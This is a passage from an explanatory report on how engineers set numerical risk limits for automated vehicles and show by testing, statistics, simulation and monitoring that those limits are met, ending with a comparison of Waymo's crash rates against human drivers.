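| Slow collision | 4 | 5%, or 0.2 | 80%, or 3.2 | 15%, or 0.6 |
| Fast collision | 1 | 60%, or 0.6 | 40%, or 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 0.8 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Limit | | 1 | 10 | |

Both injury totals are below their limits. The slow collisions that hurt nobody count towards a quality class, which would have its own limit.

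The condition applies to all incidents, but the table covers only two types. If passengers also fall 5 times per million hours, and 5% of the falls cause severe injuries and 60% cause light ones, the falls add 0.25 severe and 3 light injuries per million hours. Light injuries then rise to 6.6, which is still acceptable, but severe injuries rise to 1.05, which is over the limit.

A fast collision is 12 times as likely as a slow one to cause a severe injury (60% against 5%). Reducing fast collisions from 1 to 0.9 per million hours would lower the severe total to 0.99. The same reduction would require preventing 1.2 of the 4 slow collisions per million hours. The engineers could also make the shuttle brake more gently so that fewer passengers fall, but then it might hit more pedestrians, and they would have to recalculate the whole budget.

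### Strengths and weaknesses of the norm

The main advantage of frequencies is that engineers can add them. Under ISO 26262, engineers can divide a class A safety requirement among thousands of software parts, each of which inherits class A, and the vehicle still counts as meeting class A. But small risks add up across parts just as they do across hazards, and the norm would make this visible. The norm also sets one limit for all causes combined, so a collision counts the same whether it results from an electronic fault, a gap in the specification or a camera blinded by the sun.

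Warg and colleagues also claim that their method can guarantee a complete list of safety requirements, because every conceivable incident belongs to some type. This is true, but anyone can complete a list by adding a type for "everything else", which gives engineers nothing to design for. Under the norm, engineers still have to find out what might cause each incident, as the researchers acknowledge, but they do this when designing the vehicle instead of when setting the requirements.

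Another claim is that an automated vehicle needs no separate analysis of whether its intended function is safe. Automatic emergency braking does need one, because with a pedestrian in front and a heavy truck close behind, no specification can avoid both collisions. The argument is that an automated vehicle only has to "drive safely from A to B", which is safe by definition. It can avoid many dilemmas by slowing down early, but it could still face this one because the truck driver decides how closely to follow.

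A vehicle can also meet the norm and still be unfair. Warg and colleagues point out that if children were harder to avoid than adults, a vehicle might keep deaths well below the rate for human drivers while nearly all the victims were children. They doubt that anyone would accept this. The town could add a separate limit for children, but the shuttle would then have to tell children from adults reliably enough for engineers to use the distinction.

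Many people will also dislike a document that permits a certain number of injuries per million hours. The researchers expect this objection and reply that existing standards also allow such injuries, but less openly. That seems right, since any limit above zero allows some harm.

A more serious weakness is that all the figures in the paper are invented, and it reports no trial of the method on a real vehicle. The shares in each class would have to come from accident research and national statistics, which mostly describe human-driven cars, and a slow shuttle with a flat front may injure people differently.

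### Limits by impact speed

Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, apply the norm to collisions with pedestrians. Because severity depends heavily on impact speed, they set a minimum average time between collisions for each band of speed:

| Impact speed | Minimum average time between collisions |
|---|---|
| Below 10 km/h | 100,000 hours |
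| 10 to 20 km/h | 1 million hours |
| 20 to 30 km/h | 10 million hours |
| 30 to 40 km/h | 100 million hours |
| Above 40 km/h | 1 billion hours |

The paper refers to Swedish injury data and an estimate of the hours people drive, but each band's limit is exactly ten times the previous one, so the limits are at best rough orders of magnitude.

How well the car must perform in a single encounter depends on how often pedestrians appear on the road:

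highest permitted chance of a collision = average time between encounters ÷ required average time between collisions

Krook and colleagues assume that a car on a 50 km/h urban road meets a pedestrian in its way once in 1,000 hours. The car may hit a pedestrian at over 40 km/h in no more than one in a million of these encounters. On a highway at 100 km/h, they assume one encounter in 10 million hours, so the car may hit a pedestrian at over 40 km/h in one in 100 encounters. Both limits allow the same number of these collisions per hour, but they allow 10,000 times more risk per encounter for a stranded motorist walking along the highway than for someone crossing a street in town.

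The same calculation can set a car's speed. In earlier work described by Krook and colleagues, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues simulated how well a car's emergency braking avoids pedestrians from different starting speeds. Suppose one encounter in 5,000 on the 50 km/h road ends in an impact at 20 to 30 km/h. Such collisions would then happen on average once every 5 million hours. The norm allows at most one every 10 million hours, so the car would have to drive more slowly on that road.

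Krook and colleagues combine the norm with mathematical proof. Engineers first prove that a model of the car never hits a pedestrian if certain assumptions hold, for instance that the brakes always slow the car at least as much as its software requests. Real brakes will sometimes fail to do this, so the engineers give each assumption a permitted failure rate, chosen so that all the failures together stay within the norm. If the limit is one collision in 10 million hours, they might allow the sensors and the brakes one failure each in 20 million hours. In this way, computer scientists' strict notion of safety can support a limit that allows occasional collisions.

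### From harm to behaviour

A limit on collisions still doesn't specify how often the shuttle may brake too late or for no reason. ISO 21448 contains an example of how to calculate this. It takes the chain that leads from hazardous behaviour to harm and works backwards:

accepted rate of the behaviour = accepted rate of harm ÷ (chance of a dangerous situation × chance that nobody controls it × chance that it then injures someone)

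Suppose the accepted rate of harm is 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one injury in a million hours, and each of the three chances is 0.1. Their product is 0.001, so the limit for the behaviour is 10⁻³ per hour, or once in 1,000 hours. Testers can check for something that happens every 1,000 hours far more easily than for an injury that happens every million.

Betschinske and colleagues also work through the standard's limit on needless emergency braking, which uses distance instead of hours. The calculation starts from the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause:

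average distance between human rear-end collisions = total distance driven in a year ÷ number of rear-end collisions

If drivers in a country cover 700 billion km a year and have 350,000 such collisions, they average 2 million km per collision. Where the statistics are uncertain, the standard suggests using the highest plausible distance and the lowest plausible number of collisions, which makes the limit stricter. Engineers can also apply a safety factor, and a factor of 2 would raise the required distance to 4 million km per collision.

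The simplest version treats each needless stop as if it caused a collision, which limits the system to one needless stop in 4 million km. That is stricter than necessary, because often nobody is close behind. If another car follows closely in 10% of cases, and its driver fails to stop in 20% of those, only 2% of needless stops end in a collision. The system may then brake needlessly once in 80,000 km. The two percentages make the limit 50 times looser, so whether the limit is safe depends heavily on their accuracy.

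### Objections to the formula

Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, examined this part of ISO 21448 and found three faults. ("SOTIF" is the standard's subject, the safety of the intended functionality.)

One difficulty is that the standard's notation makes the chance of an injury depend only on the situation being out of control, when it also depends on what the vehicle did and where. Needless braking on a quiet street usually leads to a bump at worst, while late braking in front of a pedestrian can kill. If engineers take a chance of 0.1 from general accident data when the true chance for the behaviour in question is 0.5, they will permit that behaviour once in 1,000 hours when the limit should be once in 5,000.

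The formula also covers only one behaviour at a time, although several can cause the same harm. A pedestrian may be injured because the shuttle brakes too late, turns too sharply or pulls away too soon. If ten behaviours can each cause the same harm, and engineers allow each to occur 10⁻³ times per hour under the conditions above, the total rate of harm is 10⁻⁵ per hour, ten times the accepted rate. The standard doesn't mention this limitation.

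Finally, the standard's example assumes that the three chances are already known from field data. For a self-driving vehicle, they depend on the vehicle, so engineers can't simply copy them from another one. A car that works only in traffic jams will have a truck in front of it much more often than a car without that restriction, and even a preference for highways changes how often this happens.

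Putze and colleagues propose a repair. For each known way in which a harm can arise, engineers multiply four quantities, each conditional on everything before it, and then add up the results:

chance of harm ≤ sum over all known paths of (chance of the trigger × chance of the behaviour × chance of the hazardous event × chance of harm)

Their own example is a truck with plates of ice on its roof. The automated car may fail to notice the ice and follow too closely, or it may see the ice fall and swerve badly. Both can end with ice hitting the car and injuring the people inside. With invented figures per hour of driving, the calculation might look like this:

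| Step | Following too closely | Swerving badly |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Ice on the truck ahead: 10⁻³ | Ice falls from the truck ahead: 10⁻⁵ |
| Behaviour | The car doesn't increase its distance: 0.1 | The car swerves badly: 0.2 |
| Hazardous event | The ice falls: 0.01 | Another vehicle is in the next lane: 0.5 |
| Harm | The ice injures someone: 0.3 | The ice injures someone: 0.4 |
| Result | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

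If the limit for this harm is 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, each path is within it on its own, but their combined rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour exceeds it.

The sum is an upper bound, because it counts a case twice if the car both follows too closely and swerves badly. Engineers can subtract the overlap, but they then need to estimate more quantities. A greater difficulty is that the bound covers only paths that someone has identified. A mattress falling from a roof rack adds nothing to the total if nobody has thought of it. Putze and colleagues state this assumption and leave how to obtain the probabilities to future research.

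Betschinske and colleagues report these criticisms but still judge the original method clear and ready to use, as long as engineers check and document their assumptions. They describe their ratings as subjective. The disagreement comes partly from considering different systems. Betschinske and colleagues apply the method mainly to emergency braking, which intervenes rarely and has little influence on where a car drives. The objections are much stronger for a shuttle that makes every driving decision itself.

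Putze and colleagues also criticise how the standard selects hazards. Engineers must answer yes or no to whether a hazard can cause injury and whether people can generally control it, and they do not consider exposure. Putze and colleagues see this as a step backwards from the graded scales in ISO 26262. They add that neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", although one can hardly set a rate for it without knowing what counts as an instance. They suggest "behaviour of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", which at least avoids circularity. The binding parts of ISO 21448 that they examined also do not require a company to express risk in numbers.

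### Dividing a total among hazards

Adding up the paths shows whether a design exceeds its limit, but engineers need to give each hazard a share of that limit before the design is finished. Werling and colleagues give each hazard a provisional budget, which is a fraction of the overall acceptance criterion. If the risk from a hazard is too high, engineers can add protective measures, and the budget determines how reliable these must be. They can also change the product so that the dangerous situation is rarer or less severe, which Werling and colleagues find usually reduces risk the most. For the shuttle, this might mean a lower top speed or a route that avoids the school.

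Aircraft engineers have long divided risk in this way. Putze and colleagues note that civil aviation sorts failure conditions into five classes, from no effect on safety to catastrophic, and sets numerical targets for the three most serious. A catastrophic failure condition must occur less than once per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

The usual explanation of this number begins with past accidents. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these resulted from failures of the aircraft's systems, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could destroy it, and shared the total equally:

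10⁻⁷ per hour ÷ 100 failure conditions = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each

Equal shares are convenient because the team working on the rudder doesn't have to negotiate with the team working on the engines. But the figure of 100 conditions is an assumption. If an aircraft had 300 such conditions and each only just met its target, the total would be three times as high as intended. Equal shares also give a hazard that is cheap to control the same allowance as one that is nearly impossible to control. The Quantitative Risk Norm lets engineers give more of the budget to the difficult hazards, but this freedom also makes the unfair allocation to children possible.

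The total of 10⁻⁷ happens to match the EU's indicative figure for automated vehicles, but the EU figure covers deaths, while the aviation figure covers accidents caused by an aircraft's own systems. Applying the division by 100 to the shuttle would also require a list of its catastrophic failure conditions. Nobody can write a reliable list for a vehicle whose dangerous mistakes include failing to recognise a person in a grey coat.

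### Separate criteria at Waymo

A company can also judge each kind of incident separately instead of combining them all into one total. Waymo's 2025 paper *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* sets out several criteria for deciding whether a new version of the company's driving system is ready for release. If a release has to meet every criterion, a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. For example, a robotaxi that rarely injures anyone could still fail because it blocks fire engines.

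Each additional criterion makes a good vehicle more likely to fail, because test results vary by chance. If a vehicle that deserves to pass has a 95% chance of passing each of ten independent criteria, it has only a 60% chance of passing all of them. The company can loosen the criteria to compensate, but then it will also approve more vehicles that deserve to fail.

However engineers divide the risk, some of their estimates will prove wrong once the vehicles are in service. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring vehicles after release to see whether they meet the metrics the company used to approve them. Monitoring of the town's shuttle would have to cover the consequences of collisions as well as their number. In the table of pedestrian collisions, engineers assumed that 5% of slow collisions cause severe injuries. If the true share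 is 10%, severe injuries rise from 0.8 to 1 per million hours, and the shuttle is no longer below its limit, even though it hits no more people than expected.

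## How much testing shows that a limit is met

Suppose the town accepts late braking no more than once in 1,000 hours, and a shuttle runs for 500 hours without braking late. This is some evidence that the shuttle meets the limit, but only weak evidence, because a shuttle exactly at the limit would have a 61% chance of the same record, and one twice as bad would have a 37% chance. In ISO 21448, a "validation target" is a value used to argue that a system meets its acceptance criterion. Here, it is a number of test hours.

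### The basic calculation

Assume that incidents happen independently of each other and at a constant average rate R. The chance of seeing none in a testing time T is then e^(−R × T), which shrinks as T grows. Testers choose T so that a system at the limit would have only a small chance of a clean record. For a confidence level c, that chance is 1 − c:

e^(−R × T) = 1 − c

T = −ln(1 − c) ÷ R

At 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the testing time is 3 divided by the limit. A shuttle that runs for 4,000 hours a year would need:

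| Limit per hour | Hours without an incident | Time for one shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 9 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 750 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 7,500 years |

With one vehicle, the town can test the limit on late braking in the first row, but not the limits on injuries and deaths in the other two rows.

The formula also works with distance. *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), a University of York blog post by the Bosch safety engineer Simon Burton, gives a target, based on German crash statistics, of 3.85 million km between collisions on average. Showing at 95% confidence that a system meets this target takes 11.6 million km of driving without a collision.

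ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, an example in the standard uses 67%, which by the formula requires about a quarter of the testing that 99% would. They warn that lowering the level without a good reason could look like negligence.

The calculation assumes a constant incident rate, which doesn't hold if the shuttle brakes late mainly on icy mornings. Running ten shuttles at once completes the 3,000 hours sooner, but if they run only in summer, none of them will be tested on ice.

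### What a pass means

Passing at 95% confidence means that a shuttle at or above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that a shuttle that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the limit. If 100 manufacturers submitted shuttles that were all slightly worse than the limit, about five would pass, and all five would be unsafe by the town's definition.

Shuttles that meet the limit also often fail the test. A shuttle with half the permitted rate passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate passes 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a shuttle needs a rate about 1/58 of the limit.

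Testers can allow some incidents if they run the test for longer. Allowing one raises the required hours from 3 divided by the limit to about 4.7 divided by the limit, and allowing two raises them to about 6.3 divided by the limit. But testers have to choose the number in advance. Suppose the shuttle brakes late in hour 2,900 of a 3,000-hour test that allowed no incidents, and the company asks to continue to 4,740 hours under the one-incident rule. If such extensions were allowed, a shuttle exactly at the limit could pass with no incidents in 3,000 hours or one in 4,740, and its chance of passing would rise from 5% to 7.6%. Betschinske and colleagues therefore rule them out. The test has failed, and the company has to start a new one, after modifying the system if the incident was severe enough.

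Sequential tests avoid these restarts. After each incident, testers compare how well the record fits an acceptable system and an unacceptable one, and continue until one fits clearly better. However, this doesn't shorten testing for a vehicle with a clean record. Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, with a 1% risk of passing a bad system, the best-known sequential test can require less than the ordinary test's minimum distance only if testers accept more than a 92% risk of rejecting a good system.

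### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the formula to deaths on American roads. Human drivers had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles match that rate takes 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Paddock, quoted in Fortune (2016). The report concluded that existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive the necessary distances.

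The 275 million miles are a minimum, because they are enough only if nobody dies during the test. A car that is somewhat better than human drivers will still kill people, so testers must tell two similar death rates apart. For a car that is 20% better, doing so takes about 5 billion miles by RAND's method. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43, a difference just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

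Showing that an injury limit is met takes far less driving. Fortune reports 2.29 million injuries in about 3 trillion miles in 2013. By the same formula, about 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that autonomous vehicles match human drivers, and showing a 20% improvement would take about 71 million miles.

Fleets have now driven much farther than they had by 2016. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reported that Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion. Twenty million miles without a death would support a limit of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate of 2013. Waymo has since driven far more, enough to compare its crash rates with those of human drivers. But it gathered most of this evidence by carrying passengers, whereas Kalra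 and Paddock asked what a developer could show before release.

### An older argument about very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers had faced the same problem decades earlier. Showing with 95% confidence that an aircraft meets the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion hours requires 3 billion hours of testing. A thousand machines running day and night would take about 340 years to run that many hours.

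In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA's Langley Research Center in the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli argued that no statistical method avoids the need for so much testing when lives depend on the software. One of the two alternatives they considered was a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers fix bugs and then extends the curve into the future. They found that such models still need too much testing.

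The other is to have separate teams write several versions of the same program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, two given versions will fail in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. But the teams may find the same parts of the problem difficult and make related mistakes. Showing that such joint failures are rare enough would require as much testing as the voting was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli therefore conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at these failure rates.

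Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, software reliability researchers in London, similarly argued in 1993 that some systems need failure rates so low that testing alone could never provide enough confidence in any feasible time, even if no failures occurred. Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability levels anyone can scientifically justify claiming are "relatively modest".

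The RAND paper on driverless cars mentions neither of these earlier works, as the safety specialist Peter Ladkin complained on a mailing list in December 2025 (Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). The paper's formula still holds, but Phil Koopman called the paper dated in the same exchange, because researchers have since explored the limits of such calculations at length.

Littlewood and Strigini's older argument was against relying on testing *alone*, which leaves room for other kinds of evidence. The methods below all try to supplement testing, but each also adds an assumption that needs to be justified.

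### Testing the parts and combining the results

Werling and colleagues call it an "approval trap" when a developer builds a car first and then tries to prove its safety by driving it. Engineers at BMW instead built the system from redundant parts, tested the parts separately and calculated how the whole system would perform.

Their simplest example has three sensors, a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one. In 1,000 representative encounters, one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice. The engineers estimate each sensor's chance of a miss as:

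(misses + 1) ÷ (encounters + 2)

The additions prevent a sensor with a clean record from counting as perfect. They follow from treating every possible failure rate as equally plausible before the test. The three estimates are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The vote fails if two or more sensors miss the same pedestrian:

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

If the engineers tested the complete system without using their knowledge of its design, they would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, which is 100 times as many.

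The result is a best estimate, which takes less testing than showing at 95% confidence that a limit is met. In another of BMW's examples, the system runs for 2,000 hours without a lane-keeping failure, so the estimate is one failure per 2,000 hours. That is half the illustrative limit of one per 1,000 hours, but 2,000 hours without a failure show that the limit is met with only 86% confidence.

A larger problem is that the sensors may not fail independently. Suppose heavy spray hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar in one of 10,000 encounters. The vote then fails about ten times as often as calculated. The engineers would probably not notice, because there is a 90% chance that the 1,000 test encounters include no such case. To show by testing that joint failures occur in fewer than one in 100,000 encounters, they would need 300,000 encounters, three times as many as the method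 was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli's objection to voting programs therefore also applies to voting sensors.

The case for independence therefore has to come from quality evidence about the design. Werling and colleagues rely on sensors that work on different physical principles, with software trained on separate data sets. Engineers can also search the design for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply. If they find one, they can divide the test data by whether that cause was present, for example by estimating failure rates separately for spray and dry weather. This handles known causes, but if the engineers overlook one, the calculation still wrongly assumes independence.

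Dependence can also exist between parts with no technical connection. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. If engineers treat these effects as independent, they will underestimate how often a late detection coincides with a long braking distance.

BMW's engineers put such relationships into a simulation that draws random traffic situations and sensor errors. In an example with simplified figures, a vehicle sticks out into the car's lane about once every 50 hours. The simulation gives a chance of injury of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per event, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, about ten times the whole system's budget. The engineers traced most of this risk to high speed, so they limited how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane. The simulation's margin of error, about 20%, covers only the randomness of the draws, not mistakes in the model.

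Engineers can also split a chain of events instead of a machine. For the shuttle, they could count how often people step out in front of it and measure on a test track how often it fails to stop. Suppose the counts show, at 97.5% confidence, that someone steps out at most once in 100 hours. The engineers then stage 37,000 encounters without a failure, which supports a failure rate of at most one in 10,000 encounters, also at 97.5% confidence. Together, the results support a limit of one failure per million hours at 95% confidence, because the two 2.5% risks of error add up.

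At a minute per encounter, the track tests take about 600 hours, compared with 3 million hours on the road. But they can replace road tests only if the dummy on rails resembles the people in the market square. If the dummy always wears a dark coat against a light background, the tests might miss a failure to detect the pedestrian in grey.

Researchers can also shorten testing by estimating collision rates from near misses. They measure how close a vehicle comes to other road users, fit a curve to the closest encounters and extend it to a distance of zero. Betschinske and colleagues describe studies by Åsljung and colleagues that applied this method to recorded driving. The estimated collision rates were consistent with traffic statistics and required much less driving than an ordinary test. But the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. The method also assumes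 that collisions are extreme versions of near misses, which may not hold for a shuttle that never detects a pedestrian, because it may hit him without any earlier close calls.

### Including what engineers already believe

The basic formula doesn't account for what engineers know before the test, so a shuttle with carefully verified emergency brakes needs the same 3,000 hours as one whose brakes were never verified. Bayesian statistics can take such knowledge into account. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates these as test results arrive.

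A complete prior assigns a probability to every possible incident rate, and no engineer has evidence for that much detail. When a test produces few or no incidents, the detail they had to invent can determine the answer. In conservative Bayesian inference, engineers state only what they can justify, and the calculation uses whichever complete prior consistent with those statements gives the least favourable result.

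Zhao and colleagues apply this to RAND's question. They suppose that a company is 90% confident that its car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. In the least favourable case, the car is *exactly* 100 times safer with a probability of 90%, and just worse than human drivers with a probability of 10%. The odds in favour of the car are then 9 to 1. For 95% confidence, they need to be 19 to 1, and every mile without a death improves them slightly. The required distance is:

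miles = ln(19 × doubt ÷ belief) ÷ (human death rate − target death rate)

With a belief of 0.9 and a doubt of 0.1, this gives 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's 275 million. With a belief of only 0.1, it gives 476 million, so weak prior knowledge can lead to a requirement for more driving than RAND's method does. If the company started with a belief of 0.95, the formula would require no driving at all. That result is mathematically sound, since a company that is already 95% sure has nothing left to show, but it shifts the argument from the car's safety to whether the prior is justified.

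By the paper's formula, one death raises the total distance needed to support the same claim from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles. An ordinary test planned from the start to allow one death would need about 435 million. The increase is so large because the company's belief that the car is "at least 100 times safer" includes the possibility that it is almost perfect. A death would be nearly impossible for such a car, so in the least favourable case it counts heavily against that belief.

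Evidence of quality could justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that engineers look at similar systems that passed similar checks and see how many later proved free of dangerous faults. They consider this most plausible for simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car when the main software malfunctions. Such a subsystem might not need machine learning, so engineers could verify it by conventional methods.

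But a verified emergency stop helps only when it recognises that something is wrong. There is also no long record of comparable driverless cars to derive the 90% figure from, and Zhao and colleagues don't claim that it suits a target as strict as 100 times safer. Betschinske and colleagues note that there is no standard way to turn expert opinion or experience with earlier vehicles into a prior. Until there is one, they recommend starting without a preference for any failure rate, which gives up most of the reduction in testing.

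The method is easier to defend for less demanding limits. If a farm vehicle is allowed one failure per 1,000 miles, and the company is already 90% confident that it fails at most once per 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure would be enough. The basic formula would require about 3,000.

### Scenario tests and how often scenarios occur

Much ordinary driving is uneventful, so manufacturers prefer to test difficult scenarios directly. To turn the results into an incident rate, testers have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs:

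overall failure rate = sum over all scenario types of (share of the type × chance of failure in it)

With invented figures for the shuttle, the calculation might look like this:

| Scenario type | Share | Chance of failure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian crosses in plain view | 90% | 1 in 1 million | 0.9 per million |
| A pedestrian steps out beside a parked van | 9.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 per million |
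| A child runs out from behind a van at dusk | 0.1% | 1 in 100 | 10 per million |

The shuttle fails in about 12 of a million scenarios, and most of these failures occur in the rarest type, where children run out. If children run out twice as often as the engineers assumed, the shuttle fails in about 22 of a million, although every test result stays the same.

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that current practice lacks this connection to actual traffic. Testers often stop when they have covered a chosen share of scenario types, but even full coverage doesn't show how much risk remains. Statistical studies of driverless cars have mostly dealt with miles driven or individual scenarios, and Zhao and colleagues found little work on combining scenarios across all of a vehicle's operating conditions.

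They also question whether scenario tests always improve safety faster. A study of large IBM programs found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A test method can find many such bugs and hardly reduce the risk.

Which method is better depends on whether the faults are in common or rare scenarios. Suppose testers can run 1,000 tests, and the shuttle has one fault that appears in 10% of cases of a single scenario type. One team divides its tests equally among 100 types, so it runs ten tests of the relevant type and has a 65% chance of finding the fault. Another team samples scenarios as often as they occur in ordinary traffic. If the relevant type makes up 0.1% of traffic, the second team has a 10% chance of finding the fault. If the type makes up 20% of traffic, the second team is practically certain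 to find it, while the first team has a 35% chance of missing a fault that affects one in 50 scenarios in ordinary traffic.

Most scenario tests take place in simulation, so testers need to know how well the simulator represents the road. Zhao and colleagues propose comparing failure rates in the two settings. In their invented example, a vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They require 95% confidence that the true rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. The simulator fails because the observed gap is 1.15 points and the true gap could still exceed 2. An improved version with 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) passes.

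A tolerance of 2 percentage points is reasonable for near misses but useless for events that occur once in a million scenarios. A few hundred road tests will usually contain no such event, so a simulator that never produces one would appear to match reality perfectly. Two simulators can also have the same failure rate but produce quite different failures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge both problems and conclude that trust in a simulator must also depend on the quality of its physical models and development process. They leave the question of how to combine this evidence with test results to future research. Their models are a first demonstration and are not yet suitable for approving a car.

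### What resets the count

Strictly, test hours apply only to the version tested and the conditions of the test. Burton points out that every change to the driving function or its environment means starting the testing again. A company that updates its software every month would never finish a year-long test.

Restarting the mile count from zero seems excessive if the update only changes the colour of a warning light. For larger changes, Zhao, Salako and colleagues base the required mileage on how confident the engineers are that the new version is no worse than the old one. In their example, the old version has already driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million, and at 80%, about 170 million.

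The last figure is, surprisingly, higher than the 69 million for the original car, because two doubts have added up. The company was 90% confident that the old version met its target and is 80% confident that the new one is no worse, so in the least favourable case it can be only 70% confident that the new version meets the target. Engineers with direct evidence about the new version might do better to assess it separately.

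The same applies to a move to a new city, where the engineers' confidence depends on how similar the streets are. After a move or an update, quality tests supply the evidence. Engineers can replay recorded sensor data through the new software and look for differences, which Betschinske and colleagues describe as common practice. But if the old version stopped for a cyclist and the new one would have driven on, the recording can't show how the cyclist would have reacted. Moving a camera or fitting a different sensor also changes the data, so the company would have to repeat the full road test. Even a small software change can shift behaviour a great deal, and it is hard to be 99% sure that a particular change hasn't.

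The count can also stop being useful evidence if the vehicle stays the same but its surroundings change, for example if a school opens beside the shuttle's loop or roadworks change the traffic for a few months. Werling and colleagues add that automated cars may themselves change the traffic, for example if other drivers learn that these cars always give way.

### Monitoring after release

Once a vehicle is in service, test hours accumulate quickly. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 500 hours a year covers 50 million hours a year, so it could gather the 30 million hours needed to test a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour in about seven months. But the public carries the risk in the meantime. A fleet at the limit would be expected to kill three people in those seven months, or thirty if it were ten times worse.

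Companies therefore watch for warning signs that are more frequent than deaths. ISO 21448 requires monitoring after release, including checking whether the earlier estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. In an example from Werling and colleagues, a team works around the clock to analyse every emergency manoeuvre in which a car in the fleet brings itself to a stop. If such stops cluster on a stretch of road, the company shuts down automated driving there. The paper reports that BMW's system is performing within expected norms, but gives no figures that an outsider could check.

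Monitoring can also correct the assumptions behind the other methods. If the camera and the lidar keep missing the same pedestrians, the fleet data may show this, provided the radar detected them or a witness saw them. The company can then recalculate the risk with the true rate of joint failures. It can also start with a small fleet, so that fewer people are exposed while the assumptions are least certain.

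A small fleet produces less evidence, though, and the company will have to decide what to do about an early death. Suppose the limit is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and someone dies within the first million hours. A fleet exactly at the limit would have about a 10% chance of at least one death in those hours. The death is therefore weak evidence that the fleet is over the limit, and the company will usually learn more from investigating how it happened than from the rate.

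## Whether causing fewer crashes than human drivers is enough

Waymo's driverless cars have now covered enough miles for researchers to compare their crash rate with that of human drivers. Many people conclude from the result that the cars are safe enough. Their argument has three premises:

1. The cars have fewer harmful crashes per mile than human drivers.
2. The comparison is fair.
3. Lower total harm makes it acceptable to put the cars on public roads.

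Crash counts can support the claim about rates, but they can't establish the last premise, because it concerns what people should accept.

### Waymo's own figures

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares how often they crashed with an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison leaves out freeways but includes crashes that other road users caused. The approximate counts below follow from the differences Waymo publishes.

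| Kind of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 against 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 against 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 against 1.61 | 82% fewer |

If we treat the human rates as exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 79% to 85% for all injury crashes and from 85% to 99% for serious ones. The interval for serious crashes is wider because it is based on only three events.

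At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes instead of the 404 expected of human drivers, a reduction of 96%. Rear-end injury crashes were only 48% lower, at 88 instead of 169, and now make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes. A driverless car can wait before turning across traffic, but it has less influence over whether an inattentive driver hits it from behind.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but outsiders can repeat the calculation because the crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, and Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted. Its methods have also passed peer review.

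### An independent check

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, made a separate comparison for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation. They started with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and had 977 incidents after removing duplicates. Of these, 736 were crashes that happened on public roads while the automation was driving and were described well enough to use.

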